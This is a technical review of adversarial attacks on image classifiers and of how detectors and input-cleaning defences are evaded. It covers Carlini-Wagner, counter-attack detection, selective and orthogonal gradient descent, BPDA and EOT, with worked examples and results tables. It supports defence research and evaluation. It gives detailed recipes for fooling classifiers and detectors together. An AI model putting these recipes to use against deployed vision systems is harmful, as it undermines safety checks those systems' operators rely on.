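$$F(x) = \|x - x_0\|_2^2 + a\, f(x), \qquad f(x) = \max\{Z_t(x) - \max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x),\; 0\},$$

where $x_0$ is the original image, $t$ is its original class and $Z_i$ is the classifier's raw score for class $i$. The constant $a$ sets the penalty for failing to change the class. While the original class still has the highest score, the penalty pushes the image towards the boundary. Once another class wins, $f(x)$ is zero and only the distance matters, so the next step pulls the image back towards the original. A successful attack therefore settles at the boundary.

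In *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020) studied a detector that runs the Carlini-Wagner attack on every incoming image and measures how far the image has to move before its class changes. The detector rejects images that need an unusually small change. A clean image might be 0.5 from the nearest class boundary, but an attacked one only 0.01.

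Under certain assumptions, the AUC provably approaches 1 as the first attack runs for more steps. The proof covers the Euclidean version of the attack on networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. It assumes that the first attack succeeds and settles close to the boundary, and that the second uses small enough steps and a large enough penalty.

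Real networks may not meet all these conditions, so the researchers also tested the method on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, running both attacks for 1,000 steps. With the Euclidean norm in both attacks, the AUC was 0.991 on CIFAR-10 and 0.960 on ImageNet. Across all the norms they tried, it ranged from 0.892 to 0.997. The second attack also returned 4,997 of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to their original class, so it could help recover the right answer as well as detect the attack. The drawback is that every input requires a long optimisation.

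This method works well because the first attack is efficient, but an attacker can avoid leaving this trace by giving up some efficiency. If clean images are typically 0.5 from a boundary, the attacker can continue until the altered image is 0.5 beyond it. In the simplest case of a straight path, this doubles the total change from 0.5 to 1.0, but the distance that the detector measures now looks normal. The attacker can do this by adjusting the attack's confidence parameter.

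Rottmann and colleagues don't claim the detector can't be bypassed. They left the confidence parameter for future work, but expected some trace of the attack's efficiency to remain. Even a detector that can be evaded may help by forcing the attacker to make a larger change, which another detector might notice.

### Attacking what the detector receives

The noise-sensitivity study compared the activations (the values each layer computes) in a classifier for clean and attacked versions of the same images. It then attached a small detector to a layer where the difference was large. In ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, the detector followed the first block of layers.

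The experiments used five versions of PGD on CIFAR-10. The three weak versions had a budget of 0.125, and the two strong ones had a budget of 8 and larger steps. In the static test, the attacker changed only the image and ignored the detector. In the dynamic test, the attacker also changed the activations before they reached the detector. The table gives the AUCs for ResNet18.

| Detector trained on | Static, weak attacks | Static, strong attacks | Dynamic, weak attacks | Dynamic, strong attacks |
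|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak attacks | 0.996–1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000–0.005 | 1.000 |
| Strong attacks | 0.500–0.632 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.770–1.000 |

In the static results, as in those of Metzen and colleagues, training on small changes prepares a detector for large ones, but not the other way round. The researchers suggest that the training attack sets a kind of minimum size for the changes a detector flags, so a detector trained only on large changes treats smaller ones as clean.

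The dynamic attacker reduced the AUC to 0 for detectors trained on weak attacks, as long as the attack was also weak. An AUC of 0 means that the detector gives every attacked input a lower score than every clean one, whereas a detector that can't tell the two groups apart has an AUC of 0.5. The attacker has pushed the scores so far towards "clean" that the attacked inputs look cleaner than real clean inputs. A second rule that rejected suspiciously low scores would catch all of them, but an attacker who knew about that rule would stop earlier, at a score typical of clean images, and bring the AUC closer to 0.5.

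The attacker in this test also had an unusual advantage, because it could use the image to fool the classifier and then adjust the activations separately to fool the detector. Dynamic BIM has to fool both networks with one set of pixels, so the two aims compete. The researchers acknowledge that the attack in this test is much harder to carry out in practice. Someone who can change a running model's activations might also be able to change its final answer directly. An AUC of 0 here therefore doesn't mean that someone who can change only the pixels would do as well.

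The detector's success against strong attacks is also weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. The researchers suggest that it catches these attacks because they change the activations so much that the attacker can't make them look clean again. But an attacker allowed a change of 8 may choose a change of 0.125, so the weak attacks that defeated the detector were also available to the stronger attacker, whose search didn't find them. A fair score for the detector at the larger limit would be no better than its worst score at any smaller one.

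The strong attacks may not have produced recognisable pictures. The paper doesn't state its pixel scale. Its weakest attack, with a budget of 0.125, cut the classifier's accuracy to 0.21%. On a 0-to-255 scale, that budget is an eighth of one brightness level, which is probably far too small to have that effect. If the scale ran from 0 to 1, the weak budget would be about 32 brightness levels, but the strong budget would be eight times a pixel's entire range. Detecting an attack that large would be easy and not very useful.

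The researchers then retrained the detectors on altered activations, creating new attacks during training as Metzen and colleagues had done. Most of the ResNet18 detectors trained on weak attacks now scored above 0.98 against every dynamic attack, and the lowest score was 0.8. As in that earlier test, the same procedure produced the training and test attacks, which favoured the detector.

The noise-sensitivity study and Rottmann and colleagues both found that stronger attacks were easier to detect, but they use "strong" in nearly opposite ways. For Rottmann and colleagues, a strong attack reliably fools the classifier with a very small change, which leaves the image close to a decision boundary. In the noise-sensitivity study, a strong attack has a large budget and large steps, which leave a large disturbance in the activations. The least detectable attack therefore depends on the detector,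 since one detector more easily catches attacks that make very small changes and the other more easily catches attacks with large budgets and steps.

### Does it help to adapt only the step size?

Some attacks, such as Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD, shrink their steps as they run but ignore any detector.

Large steps move a pixel towards its best value quickly, and smaller steps then bring it closer. Suppose the classifier's loss is highest when the pixel has changed by 2.6, and the attack takes steps of 2. Starting from zero, the change goes to 2, then 4, then back to 2, and never gets closer than 0.6 to the best value. If the attack instead halves the step to 1 after reaching 2, the change goes to 3, and halving the step again brings it to 2.5, which is 0.1 away.

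If the attack uses only the classifier's loss, this improvement makes the misclassification more confident, which could make the attack harder or easier to detect. Moving the image further from the decision boundary would help it evade the counter-attack detector, but a more heavily altered image might be easier for a network trained on BIM to recognise.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *PGD-Imp*, use a different schedule to make the change less visible. They fix the step sizes $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_T$ in advance so that they add up to the budget:

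$$\alpha_t = \eta_t\,\beta, \qquad \beta = \frac{\epsilon}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t}, \qquad \text{so that} \quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t = \epsilon.$$

The numbers $\eta_t$ set the relative size of each step and, in the main version, rise steadily towards 1. With a budget of 8 and four steps, values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give steps of 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2. A pixel that moves in the same direction every time ends exactly at the edge of the budget, so the attack doesn't need to clip it.

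PGD-Imp usually stops long before that. Once the changes are large enough to survive rounding to whole brightness levels, it checks the rounded image after every step and stops when the classifier mislabels it. With a budget of 8 and up to 100 steps, it fooled the classifier ResNet-50 on all 1,000 test images after an average of 34 steps. By then it had used only about 12% of the budget, because the early steps are small. No pixel value changed by more than one brightness level.

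Increasing the step size over the attack contributed only a small part of this improvement. With early stopping, the average Euclidean change was 0.96 for 100 equal steps and 0.89 for increasing steps. Steps that shrank over the attack did slightly worse, at 1.03. Li and colleagues suggest that increasing steps work best because they are still small when the attack stops, so the image doesn't overshoot the boundary by much.

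PGD-Imp therefore leaves the image just across a class boundary, as BIM-A and the Carlini-Wagner attack do. A person would have great difficulty seeing the change, but the counter-attack detector is designed to find images that close to a boundary. Li and colleagues measured how often the attack succeeded and how visible the change was, so their results don't show whether a detector would catch it.

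Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework*, studied how step size affects transfer, the use of images made to fool one classifier against another. They attacked Inception v3 with a version of BIM that adds random changes to the image and momentum, which carries part of the previous direction into each step. They used a perturbation budget of 16 and step sizes from 1.6 to 16, then tested the altered images on three ordinary classifiers and three adversarially trained ones.

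Large steps worked better against the ordinary classifiers, and small steps against the defended ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that the ordinary classifiers respond to changes much as Inception v3 does, so even a coarse search finds images that fool them, whereas the defended classifiers respond differently, so only small steps find suitable images. More steps generally helped too, but with this attack the success rate against the defended classifiers eventually fell, probably because the images became too specialised to Inception v3.

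The defended models in this test were classifiers with different weights, and none could reject an input, so the result is not evidence that small steps evade defences in general. Dynamic BIM also needed small steps, but it needed them to balance the classifier's gradient against the detector's.

Other attacks give each pixel its own step size. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, replace the sign function, which moves every pixel equally far, with a scaling based on a running average of past values. In simplified form, a pixel with gradient $g_i$ moves by

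$$\Delta_i = \alpha\,\frac{g_i}{\sqrt{v_i}},$$

where $v_i$ is an average of squared values from earlier steps. If $v_i$ is just the current $g_i^2$, the fraction equals the sign of $g_i$ and the attack moves like PGD again. The full method, AdaMI, uses momentum in place of the current gradient, both in the direction and in the average. Long, Tao and colleagues, in *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks*, combine a similar step size with momentum that also adjusts itself during the attack.

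The aims of these studies differ enough that their success rates shouldn't be read as evidence about detection.

| Study | How the steps change | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Rise over time and add up to the budget | Success against the attacked classifier, and visibility |
| Xie and colleagues | Stay constant within each attack, with ten sizes compared | Success against other classifiers, some adversarially trained |
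| Tao and colleagues | Differ for each pixel, using past momentum | Transfer to other classifiers, stability and visibility |
| Long and colleagues | Differ for each pixel, using past gradients | Success across eight classifiers, and visibility |

A better step size helps an attacker maximise the attack's objective more effectively. Any effect on a detector is accidental if that objective contains only the classifier's loss. When the detector's loss is included too, adjusting the step size could help the attacker find images that fool both the classifier and the detector.

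## How do later attacks fool a classifier and a detector together?

Dynamic BIM combines the classifier's and the detector's gradients with the same weights at every step. Carlini and Wagner joined the two networks into one and attacked it. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that pursues one goal at a time, either fooling the classifier or evading the detector, and switches between them as it runs. Both methods defeated detectors that had caught nearly every fixed attack. Neither is always the best choice, and against one recent detector a weighted sum worked better than switching between goals.

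### Treating "adversarial" as one more class

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection schemes from seven papers, mostly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. To attack a detector that is a separate network, they built a combined classifier $G$ with one extra class, "adversarial". Let $Z_F(x)_i$ be the original classifier's raw score for class $i$, and let $Z_D(x)$ be the detector's raw score, which is positive when the detector rejects the image. Each of the $N$ ordinary classes keeps its original score in $G$, and the extra class gets

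$$G(x)_{N+1} = \big(1 + Z_D(x)\big) \times \max_{j} Z_F(x)_j.$$

Suppose the classifier gives three classes scores of 2, 6 and 1. If the detector's score is 0.5, the extra class gets 1.5 × 6 = 9, which is the highest score. If the detector's score is −0.5, the extra class gets only 0.5 × 6 = 3, so $G$ picks the second class. As long as the classifier's top score is positive, $G$ picks "adversarial" exactly when the detector rejects the image. An attacker who makes $G$ pick a wrong ordinary class has therefore fooled both networks.

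Carlini and Wagner then ran their own attack on $G$. For a chosen wrong class $t$, it minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big\{\max_{i \neq t} G(x')_i - G(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big\}.$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how large a lead class $t$ should have, and a binary search finds a suitable $c$. The inner maximum is the highest current score among the rival classes. If the true class has that score, the next step works against the classifier, and if the "adversarial" class has it, the step works mainly against the detector. The attacker still has to balance the loss against the size of the change, but no longer needs a separate weight for the detector.

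This attack sets no fixed limit on the size of the change, so Carlini and Wagner judged a defence by how much it increased the smallest change that succeeded. The table gives the mean Euclidean size of the change without a detector and with each detector, when the attacker has full knowledge of the detector.

| What the detector uses | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| An extra output class in the classifier | 2.05 → 2.26 | Less than 5% larger |
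| A separate network that examines the image | 2.05 → 2.31 | Less than 5% larger |
| A separate network that examines the classifier's features (Metzen and colleagues) | No figure | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| How typical the features are of the predicted class | 2.05 → 3.81 | Failed even against attacks that ignored it |
| How much predictions vary when random units are off | 2.05 → 3.68 | About five times larger, at 1.1 |

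The other five schemes did no better. One blurred the image before classifying it, but blurring works like an extra layer of the network, so the attacker can compute gradients through it. The attack needed no larger a change to the image than it did without blurring.

Three schemes used principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data varies along them. The first looked for unusual changes along the lowest-ranked, or minor, directions. It worked on MNIST only because the border pixels of real digits are nearly always zero, and an attacker could evade it by changing the image only along the major directions. The second discarded the minor directions before classification, but even its most robust version was easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network. The third examined the classifier's inner layers and failed even against attacks not designed to evade it.

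The last scheme, a statistical test on whole sets of images, also failed without an adaptive attack. It did not detect even a set of 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images.

### What happened to the detector of Metzen and colleagues

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this detector on the same type of CIFAR-10 classifier and attached it after the first group of blocks. It caught 99% of images from FGSM and another simple attack. When they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack without trying to fool the detector, their best copy caught 81% of the attack images but wrongly rejected 28% of clean ones. They found the detector very hard to train, so a better-trained copy might have done somewhat better on that test.

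The attack on $G$ then defeated the detector completely. The required change grew by 34%, more than for the other two network-based detectors, but from a very low level. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.227 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is about one brightness level out of 255 per value. People could not tell the altered images from the originals.

Carlini and Wagner did not test the detector hardened by dynamic adversary training, so their result applies only to the static detector. It extends the finding of Metzen and colleagues to a stronger attack that targets a specific wrong class.

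### When the combined network did not work

The construction failed against only one detector, which switches off random units and measures how much the predictions vary. When Carlini and Wagner included this measure of uncertainty in $G$, the detector still caught 60% of the attacks.

They traced the problem to the detector computing its uncertainty from the classifier's final probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, whereas raw scores vary much less. As a result, no single value of $c$ suited the whole search, and gradient descent made poor progress.

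Carlini and Wagner dropped the detector's score from the attack. They made several fixed copies of the classifier, each with different units switched off, and looked for one image that all the copies would assign to the same wrong class. If the copies agree, the predictions hardly vary, so the detector does not flag the image. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The detector did force a much larger change to the image than before, although people still could not see the change on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

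The defence detected 60% of attacks because the attack's loss function was weak. Replacing that function got almost every attack through. An attacker who had stopped at 60% detection would have concluded that the defence partly worked.

### Why a weighted sum can fail

The most common way to attack a classifier and a detector together is to add their losses, with a weight $\lambda$ on the detector's loss. If $u$ is the direction of fastest progress against the classifier and $v$ is the direction of fastest progress against the detector, a step on the weighted sum follows $u + \lambda v$.

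Suppose an image has two pixels, with $u = (3, 1)$ and $v = (-2, 2)$. Brightening the second pixel helps with both networks, but they pull the first in opposite directions. The combined step is $(3 - 2\lambda,\; 1 + 2\lambda)$. For a small step, progress against each network is proportional to the dot product of the step with that network's direction:

$$\text{classifier: } 10 - 4\lambda, \qquad \text{detector: } 8\lambda - 4.$$

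Both are positive only if the weight $\lambda$ lies between 0.5 and 2.5. Below this range the image looks more adversarial to the detector, and above it the classifier moves back towards the right answer.

Suppose that a few steps later the detector's gradient has shrunk to a tenth of its size, $(-0.2, 0.2)$, while the classifier's is unchanged. The useful range for $\lambda$ becomes 5 to 25, which does not overlap with the earlier one. If $\lambda$ stayed at 1, the classifier's gradient would dominate the sum, and the step would move the input closer to being detected. Bryniarski and colleagues make the general point that the weight has to suit both the start and the end of the search, and that sometimes no single value does.

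Dynamic BIM takes the sign of each gradient before combining them, which removes differences in size. But their directions can conflict, and the attacker still has to choose $\sigma$.

Gradients can also cancel. If $u = (3, 1)$ and $v = (-3, -1)$, the sum with $\lambda = 1$ is zero and the attack stops moving. With any other weight, the step helps against one network and hurts against the other. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured how closely real gradients oppose each other. For 1,000 images from successful PGD attacks, they compared the direction that promotes misclassification with the direction that lowers one of their detector's two scores. The median cosine between them was −0.762, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means at right angles, and the cosine was negative for 99.8% of the images.

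Even when the gradients do not cancel, optimizing a weighted sum can use the perturbation budget on a goal that the attacker has already met. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste. Suppose a detector rejects images with scores above zero. An attack might push the score down to −5 while the classifier still gives the right answer. A score just below zero would have been enough, and the attacker could have used the rest of the perturbation against the classifier.

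Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, also argue that summed losses conflict. They attribute this partly to accuracy and robustness competing for a model's limited capacity. That competition arises when training a model to do both, but here the attacker changes only the pixels and both networks stay fixed, so the relevant conflict is between the gradients.

### Selective gradient descent

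The simpler attack by Bryniarski and colleagues removes the weight and works on one network per step:

1. Run the current image through the classifier.
2. If the classifier doesn't yet give the target class, take a step that makes the target class more likely.
3. If it does, take a step that lowers the detector's score.
4. Bring the image back within the budget if it has moved outside, and repeat.

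In the untargeted version, the attacker accepts any wrong class, so the second step raises the loss on the true class until the classifier makes a mistake.

The relative size of the two gradients no longer matters, because the attack never adds them. It also never uses a step to make an existing misclassification more confident. However, it keeps lowering the detector's score after the detector has accepted the image, which helps if the attacker doesn't know how strict the defender's threshold will be.

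Lapid and colleagues wrote a slightly different version and used it to train detectors. It adds both losses while neither network is fooled, then drops each loss once the attacker has fooled the corresponding network. This can bring back the problems of a weighted sum at the start of the search.

Selective descent can oscillate without making progress when the classifier's and detector's gradients point in nearly opposite directions. A step against the detector then undoes the last step against the classifier, which labels the image correctly again, and the attack has to switch back to the classifier.

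### Orthogonal gradient descent

Orthogonal gradient descent chooses its goal in the same way, but removes from the chosen direction any part that would affect the other network. In the notation above, it moves along

$$d = \begin{cases} u - \dfrac{u \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v & \text{if the classifier is not yet fooled,} \\[2ex] v - \dfrac{u \cdot v}{u \cdot u}\, u & \text{if it is.} \end{cases}$$

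Take $u = (3, 1)$ and $v = (-2, 2)$ again, and suppose the attacker has already fooled the classifier, so it is the detector's turn. The dot product of the two directions is −4, and $u \cdot u$ is 10. The new direction is

$$d = (-2, 2) + 0.4 \times (3, 1) = (-0.8,\; 2.4).$$

Its dot product with $u$ is −2.4 + 2.4 = 0, so to first order the classifier's loss stays the same. Its dot product with $v$ is 1.6 + 4.8 = 6.4, so the step still makes progress against the detector. The selective attack would have followed $(-2, 2)$, making faster progress against the detector, at a rate of 8, but reversing progress against the classifier at a rate of 4.

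If the classifier had still been right, the step would have been $(3, 1) + 0.5 \times (-2, 2) = (2, 2)$. That step would help fool the classifier and leave the detector's score unchanged to first order.

"To first order" means the result is exact only for very small steps. A longer step can change the classifier's loss because the gradient changes along the way. Clipping the image to the budget can also leave the step no longer perpendicular to the gradient, because it limits the change in some pixels and not others.

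Taking signs, as BIM does, would also spoil it. The signs of $(-0.8, 2.4)$ are $(-1, +1)$, and a step in that direction loses 2 against the classifier. Bryniarski and colleagues write their update with the gradient itself rather than its sign.

Anyone implementing the attack should also check the formula, because the version printed in the 2021 paper, and again by Lapid and colleagues, projects the wrong gradient if read in the usual notation. In the example it would give $(-3, 3)$, which is the detector's own direction, only longer. The text of the 2021 paper says the step should be at right angles to the other gradient, which is the version worked out above.

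The more strongly the goals conflict, the less of the gradient remains after the subtraction. At the median cosine that Yun and colleagues measured, −0.762, about 65% of its length remains. If the gradients were exactly opposite, nothing would remain and the attack would stop, as an attack that uses a weighted sum can.

When the two gradients point in similar directions, removing their overlap slows the attack. With $u = (3, 1)$ and $v = (2, 2)$, a plain step along $v$ would help against both networks. The orthogonal step, $(-0.4, 1.2)$, reduces progress against the detector from 8 to 1.6 and makes no progress against the classifier.

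### Results against four detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tested the attacks on four detectors that nobody had broken before.

*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) introduced the honeypot detector, which deliberately gives attackers an easy target. The defender trains the classifier to assign any image with a certain hidden pattern to a certain class. An attack that follows the gradient towards that class tends to produce features like the pattern's, and the detector rejects images with those features. The inventors reported catching at least 94% of examples from six attacks while wrongly rejecting 5% of clean images. They also proved that following a honeypot is enough to fool the classifier, but acknowledged that an attacker need not follow one.

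*DLA* (2019) introduces Dense Layer Analysis, which trains a six-layer network on the activations of the classifier's dense (fully connected) layers. The training data come from attacks such as PGD, BIM and DeepFool, and the paper recommends a separate detector for each attack. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's predictions with those of a second network that first transforms the image. The fourth detector comes from steganalysis, the search for hidden messages in files, and uses differences between neighbouring pixels.

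The first three tests used CIFAR-10 and the last used ImageNet. The budgets were 0.01 and 0.031 under the maximum norm on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 2.5 and 8 brightness levels. An attack succeeded only if the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong class and the detector accepted the image. The table gives success rates with the detector's threshold set to reject 5% or 50% of clean images. The reported figures are the highest success rates the detectors' inventors had found, as given by Bryniarski and colleagues.

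| Detector | Budget | Reported | Selective, 5% | Orthogonal, 5% | Selective, 50% | Orthogonal, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 0.01 | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 50.5% | 93% |
| Honeypot | 0.031 | – | 99.6% | 100% | 62.8% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | 0.01 | At most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 44.1% | 16.3% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | 0.031 | – | 100% | 100% | 86.5% | 71.8% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | 0.01 | At most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 49.1% | 76.6% |
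| Sensitivity Inconsistency | 0.031 | – | 100% | 100% | 88.6% | 98.4% |
| Steganalysis | 0.01 | 3% | – | 98.8% | – | 54% |
| Steganalysis | 0.031 | 3% | – | 100% | – | 62% |

At least one attack succeeded every time against each detector at the larger budget and a false positive rate of 5%. At the smaller budget, Dense Layer Analysis stopped 17% of selective attacks and 63% of orthogonal ones, so Bryniarski and colleagues' summary of 0% accuracy with 0% detection doesn't hold there.

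A threshold that rejects half of all clean images would make a detector useless in practice, but it gives extra information about the attacks. If adversarial images were indistinguishable from clean ones, the detector would reject half of them too, and the attack could succeed at most 50% of the time. Success rates of 93% or 98.4% mean that the altered images look more normal to the detector than typical clean images do. (The text of the paper puts honeypot success at this threshold above 99.9%, which disagrees with the 92% and 93% in its own table.)

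Neither attack was consistently better. The orthogonal attack did much better against the honeypot and Sensitivity Inconsistency detectors at the 50% threshold, and the selective attack did better against Dense Layer Analysis. Bryniarski and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps the gradients agreed more often for Dense Layer Analysis, so removing their overlap also removed useful progress.

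The evidence that the honeypot and Dense Layer Analysis detectors fail is strong, because their inventors received the adversarial images and confirmed that the images evaded detection. Both teams had also tested their detectors against adaptive attacks of their own. The evidence against the steganalysis detector is less direct, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt it with a small neural network in place of its original decision method. They therefore tested whether the detector's features can reveal an attack, not the exact detector its inventors had proposed.

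The results do not show how much of the success comes from avoiding a weighted sum, because Bryniarski and colleagues compared their method with the attacks that each detector's inventors had tried, not with a carefully tuned weighted sum on the same four detectors. They also advise against applying their method blindly, since other ways to avoid wasting perturbation may suit a particular defence better.

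### A weighted sum that did better

Yun and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. Their detector, RLT, combines two tests fitted using only clean images. The first uses small networks to reconstruct the classifier's intermediate features from its last layer, and checks for large errors concentrated in a few layers. The second applies slight learned transformations to the image and measures how much the prediction changes.

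They tested RLT and BEYOND on CIFAR-10 with the orthogonal attack. BEYOND is a detector that uses a second large network to compare an image with altered copies of itself. Their score is the share of images, among those classified correctly before the attack, on which the attacker failed to fool the classifier and detector together. With a false positive rate of 5% and a budget of 8/255, RLT scored 33.7% and BEYOND 13.8%. At the smaller budget of 0.01, BEYOND scored 88.4% and RLT 75.4%.

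Yun and colleagues also list figures for the four older detectors, but each is exactly 100% minus the orthogonal success rate in the table above, so they seem to repeat the 2021 results rather than report a second test. The figures also make Dense Layer Analysis look stronger than it is. It scores 62.6% at the smaller budget only because the list leaves out the more successful selective attack.

The researchers then attacked RLT with PGD, using a plain weighted sum to raise the classifier's loss and lower the detector's score. One part of RLT blocks gradients, so they used an approximation there. They tried weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 on the detector's score.

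| Attack on RLT at 8/255 | Score at 5% false positives | Score at 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| Weighted sum, $\lambda = 0.25$ | 23.4% | 74.8% |
| Weighted sum, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 22.6% | 73.0% |
| Weighted sum, $\lambda = 1$ | 20.7% | 68.5% |

All three weighted attacks beat the orthogonal one, even though the gradients for the reconstruction test conflicted on almost every image. A weighted sum can therefore work despite the conflict. The gap may also reflect other differences between the attacks, such as how each handled the part that blocks gradients. The largest weight lowered the score most on average, so a still larger one might have lowered it further. However, results for the largest weight varied widely between runs at 5% false positives.

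When Yun and colleagues paired RLT with an adversarially trained classifier, its score against the weighted attack rose to over 93% at 5% false positives. This is a large improvement, but they tested only three weights and one kind of search. They leave stronger optimisation and repeated restarts to future work, and results on the 2017 dropout detector show how much a different loss can change such a result.

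### Joint losses in 2026

Newer detector papers still combine fooling the classifier and fooling the detector in one objective. The detector in *USAD* (2026) compares a group of incoming images with clean data and computes one statistic for the whole group. In the paper's adaptive test on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, PGD maximises the classifier's total loss on the images minus that statistic, with no adjustable weight between the two terms.

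The classifier's loss could dominate this objective. Changing one image in a group of 100 has its full effect on that image's loss, but if the detector's statistic is an average over the group, the effect on the statistic is divided by about 100. The detector's share of each gradient would then shrink as the group grows. Trying several weights for the two terms, or taking selective steps, would show whether this weakens the attack.

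*GraphRectify* (2026), on transferring detectors from one classifier to another, uses four attacks that each try to cause a misclassification and evade the detector. They include FGSM, 20-step PGD and a 100-step attack modelled on Auto-PGD, which also uses momentum and keeps the best version of each image. This is especially useful when there are two networks to fool, because an image may fool both halfway through the search but only one by the last step.

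## How are attacks adapted to defences that clean or randomise the input?

A defence that cleans or randomises the input outputs only the predicted class, so the attacker's goal is the same as against an undefended classifier, whereas a detector adds a second network to fool. The difficulty is getting a useful gradient through the defence. Attackers can replace the cleaning step with a smooth approximation when they calculate the gradient, average the gradient over the defence's random choices, or use enough computation to get an exact gradient through a long cleaning process. These methods reduced most early defences to 0% accuracy or close to it. Purifiers built on diffusion models have kept more accuracy, though far less than their inventors first reported.

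### Three ways to lose the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner) describes three ways a defence can stop BIM or PGD from making progress.

When a cleaning step rounds pixel values, a small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the step's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Backpropagation multiplies the classifier's gradient by this zero, so BIM doesn't move the pixel.

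A random step, such as resizing the picture by a random amount, has a gradient, but the gradient changes each time the step runs. A change that helps the attacker at one size may do nothing at another.

A generative purifier may run a large network dozens or hundreds of times on each image. The purifier's gradient is a product of one factor per run, so it can become extremely small or large. Over 100 runs, factors of 0.9 would multiply to about 0.00003, and factors of 1.1 to nearly 14,000. Ordinary backpropagation must also keep the intermediate values of every run in memory.

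Adversarial examples can still exist despite these effects. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. Seven relied on these effects, and new attacks broke six of them completely and the other partly.

### A stand-in for the backward pass

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence when it computes the prediction and a smooth substitute when it computes the gradient. Let $g$ be the cleaning step and $f$ the classifier. Cleaning is supposed to leave the image looking much the same, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the simplest substitute is a function that leaves its input unchanged. The attacker then uses

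$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

In words, the attacker cleans the image, calculates the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to the original.

Suppose the input is a single pixel $x$ with a value between 0 and 1, and a defence $g$ rounds it to 0 if it is below 0.5 and to 1 otherwise. The classifier computes the score $s = 2g(x) - 1$ and is wrong when $s$ is above zero. The pixel starts at 0.48, and the attack takes steps of 0.03.

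| | Pixel | After rounding | Score $s$ | Gradient used | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.48 | 0 | −1 | 2 × 0 = 0 | None |
| BPDA, step 1 | 0.48 | 0 | −1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | Up by 0.03 |
| BPDA, after step 1 | 0.51 | 1 | +1 | | Attack has succeeded |

A change of 0.03 is just within the common budget of 8/255, but rounding turns it into a change of 1 in the classifier's input. Such coarse rounding blocks small changes to most pixels but magnifies them in pixels near the threshold, so an attacker who can find those pixels may succeed.

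The approximate gradient is often slightly wrong, so BPDA tends to need more steps than an ordinary attack. The attacker still uses the real defence for the prediction, and uses the substitute only to compute the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute for both, the attack either failed completely or became many times less effective.

The substitute can be a function other than the identity. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each abrupt switch from 0 to 1 with a ramp.

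### Averaging over random choices

Against a random defence, the attacker uses Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which looks for a change that works on average. If $t$ is one random transformation, the gradient of the average output is the average of the gradients, which the attacker estimates from $k$ random draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x f(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

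Suppose that brightening a pixel helps the attacker in 60% of random draws and hurts by the same amount in the other 40%. A gradient from one draw points the wrong way 40% of the time. Averaging over 20 draws lowers this to about 13%, and in another 12% of cases the draws cancel out and the pixel doesn't change. Each step then takes 20 times as much computation.

The attacker can combine the two methods when a defence is both random and impossible to differentiate, which gives the attack usually written BPDA+EOT.

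### The input-cleaning defences of 2018

The table lists Athalye and colleagues' results for defences that change the input. Budgets use the maximum norm on a 0-to-1 scale unless otherwise stated.

| Defence | Dataset and budget | Attack | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | BPDA | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | BPDA | 80% | 30% |
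| Cropping and rescaling | ImageNet, root-mean-square | EOT | – | – |
| Reducing the number of brightness levels | ImageNet, root-mean-square | BPDA | – | – |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, root-mean-square | BPDA | – | – |
| Dropping random pixels and filling them in smoothly | ImageNet, root-mean-square | BPDA+EOT | – | – |
| Quilting from patches of clean images | ImageNet, root-mean-square | BPDA+EOT | – | – |
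| Strongest of the five ImageNet transformations above | ImageNet, root-mean-square | As above | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | EOT | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | BPDA | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, 0.005 root-mean-square | BPDA | – | 55% |
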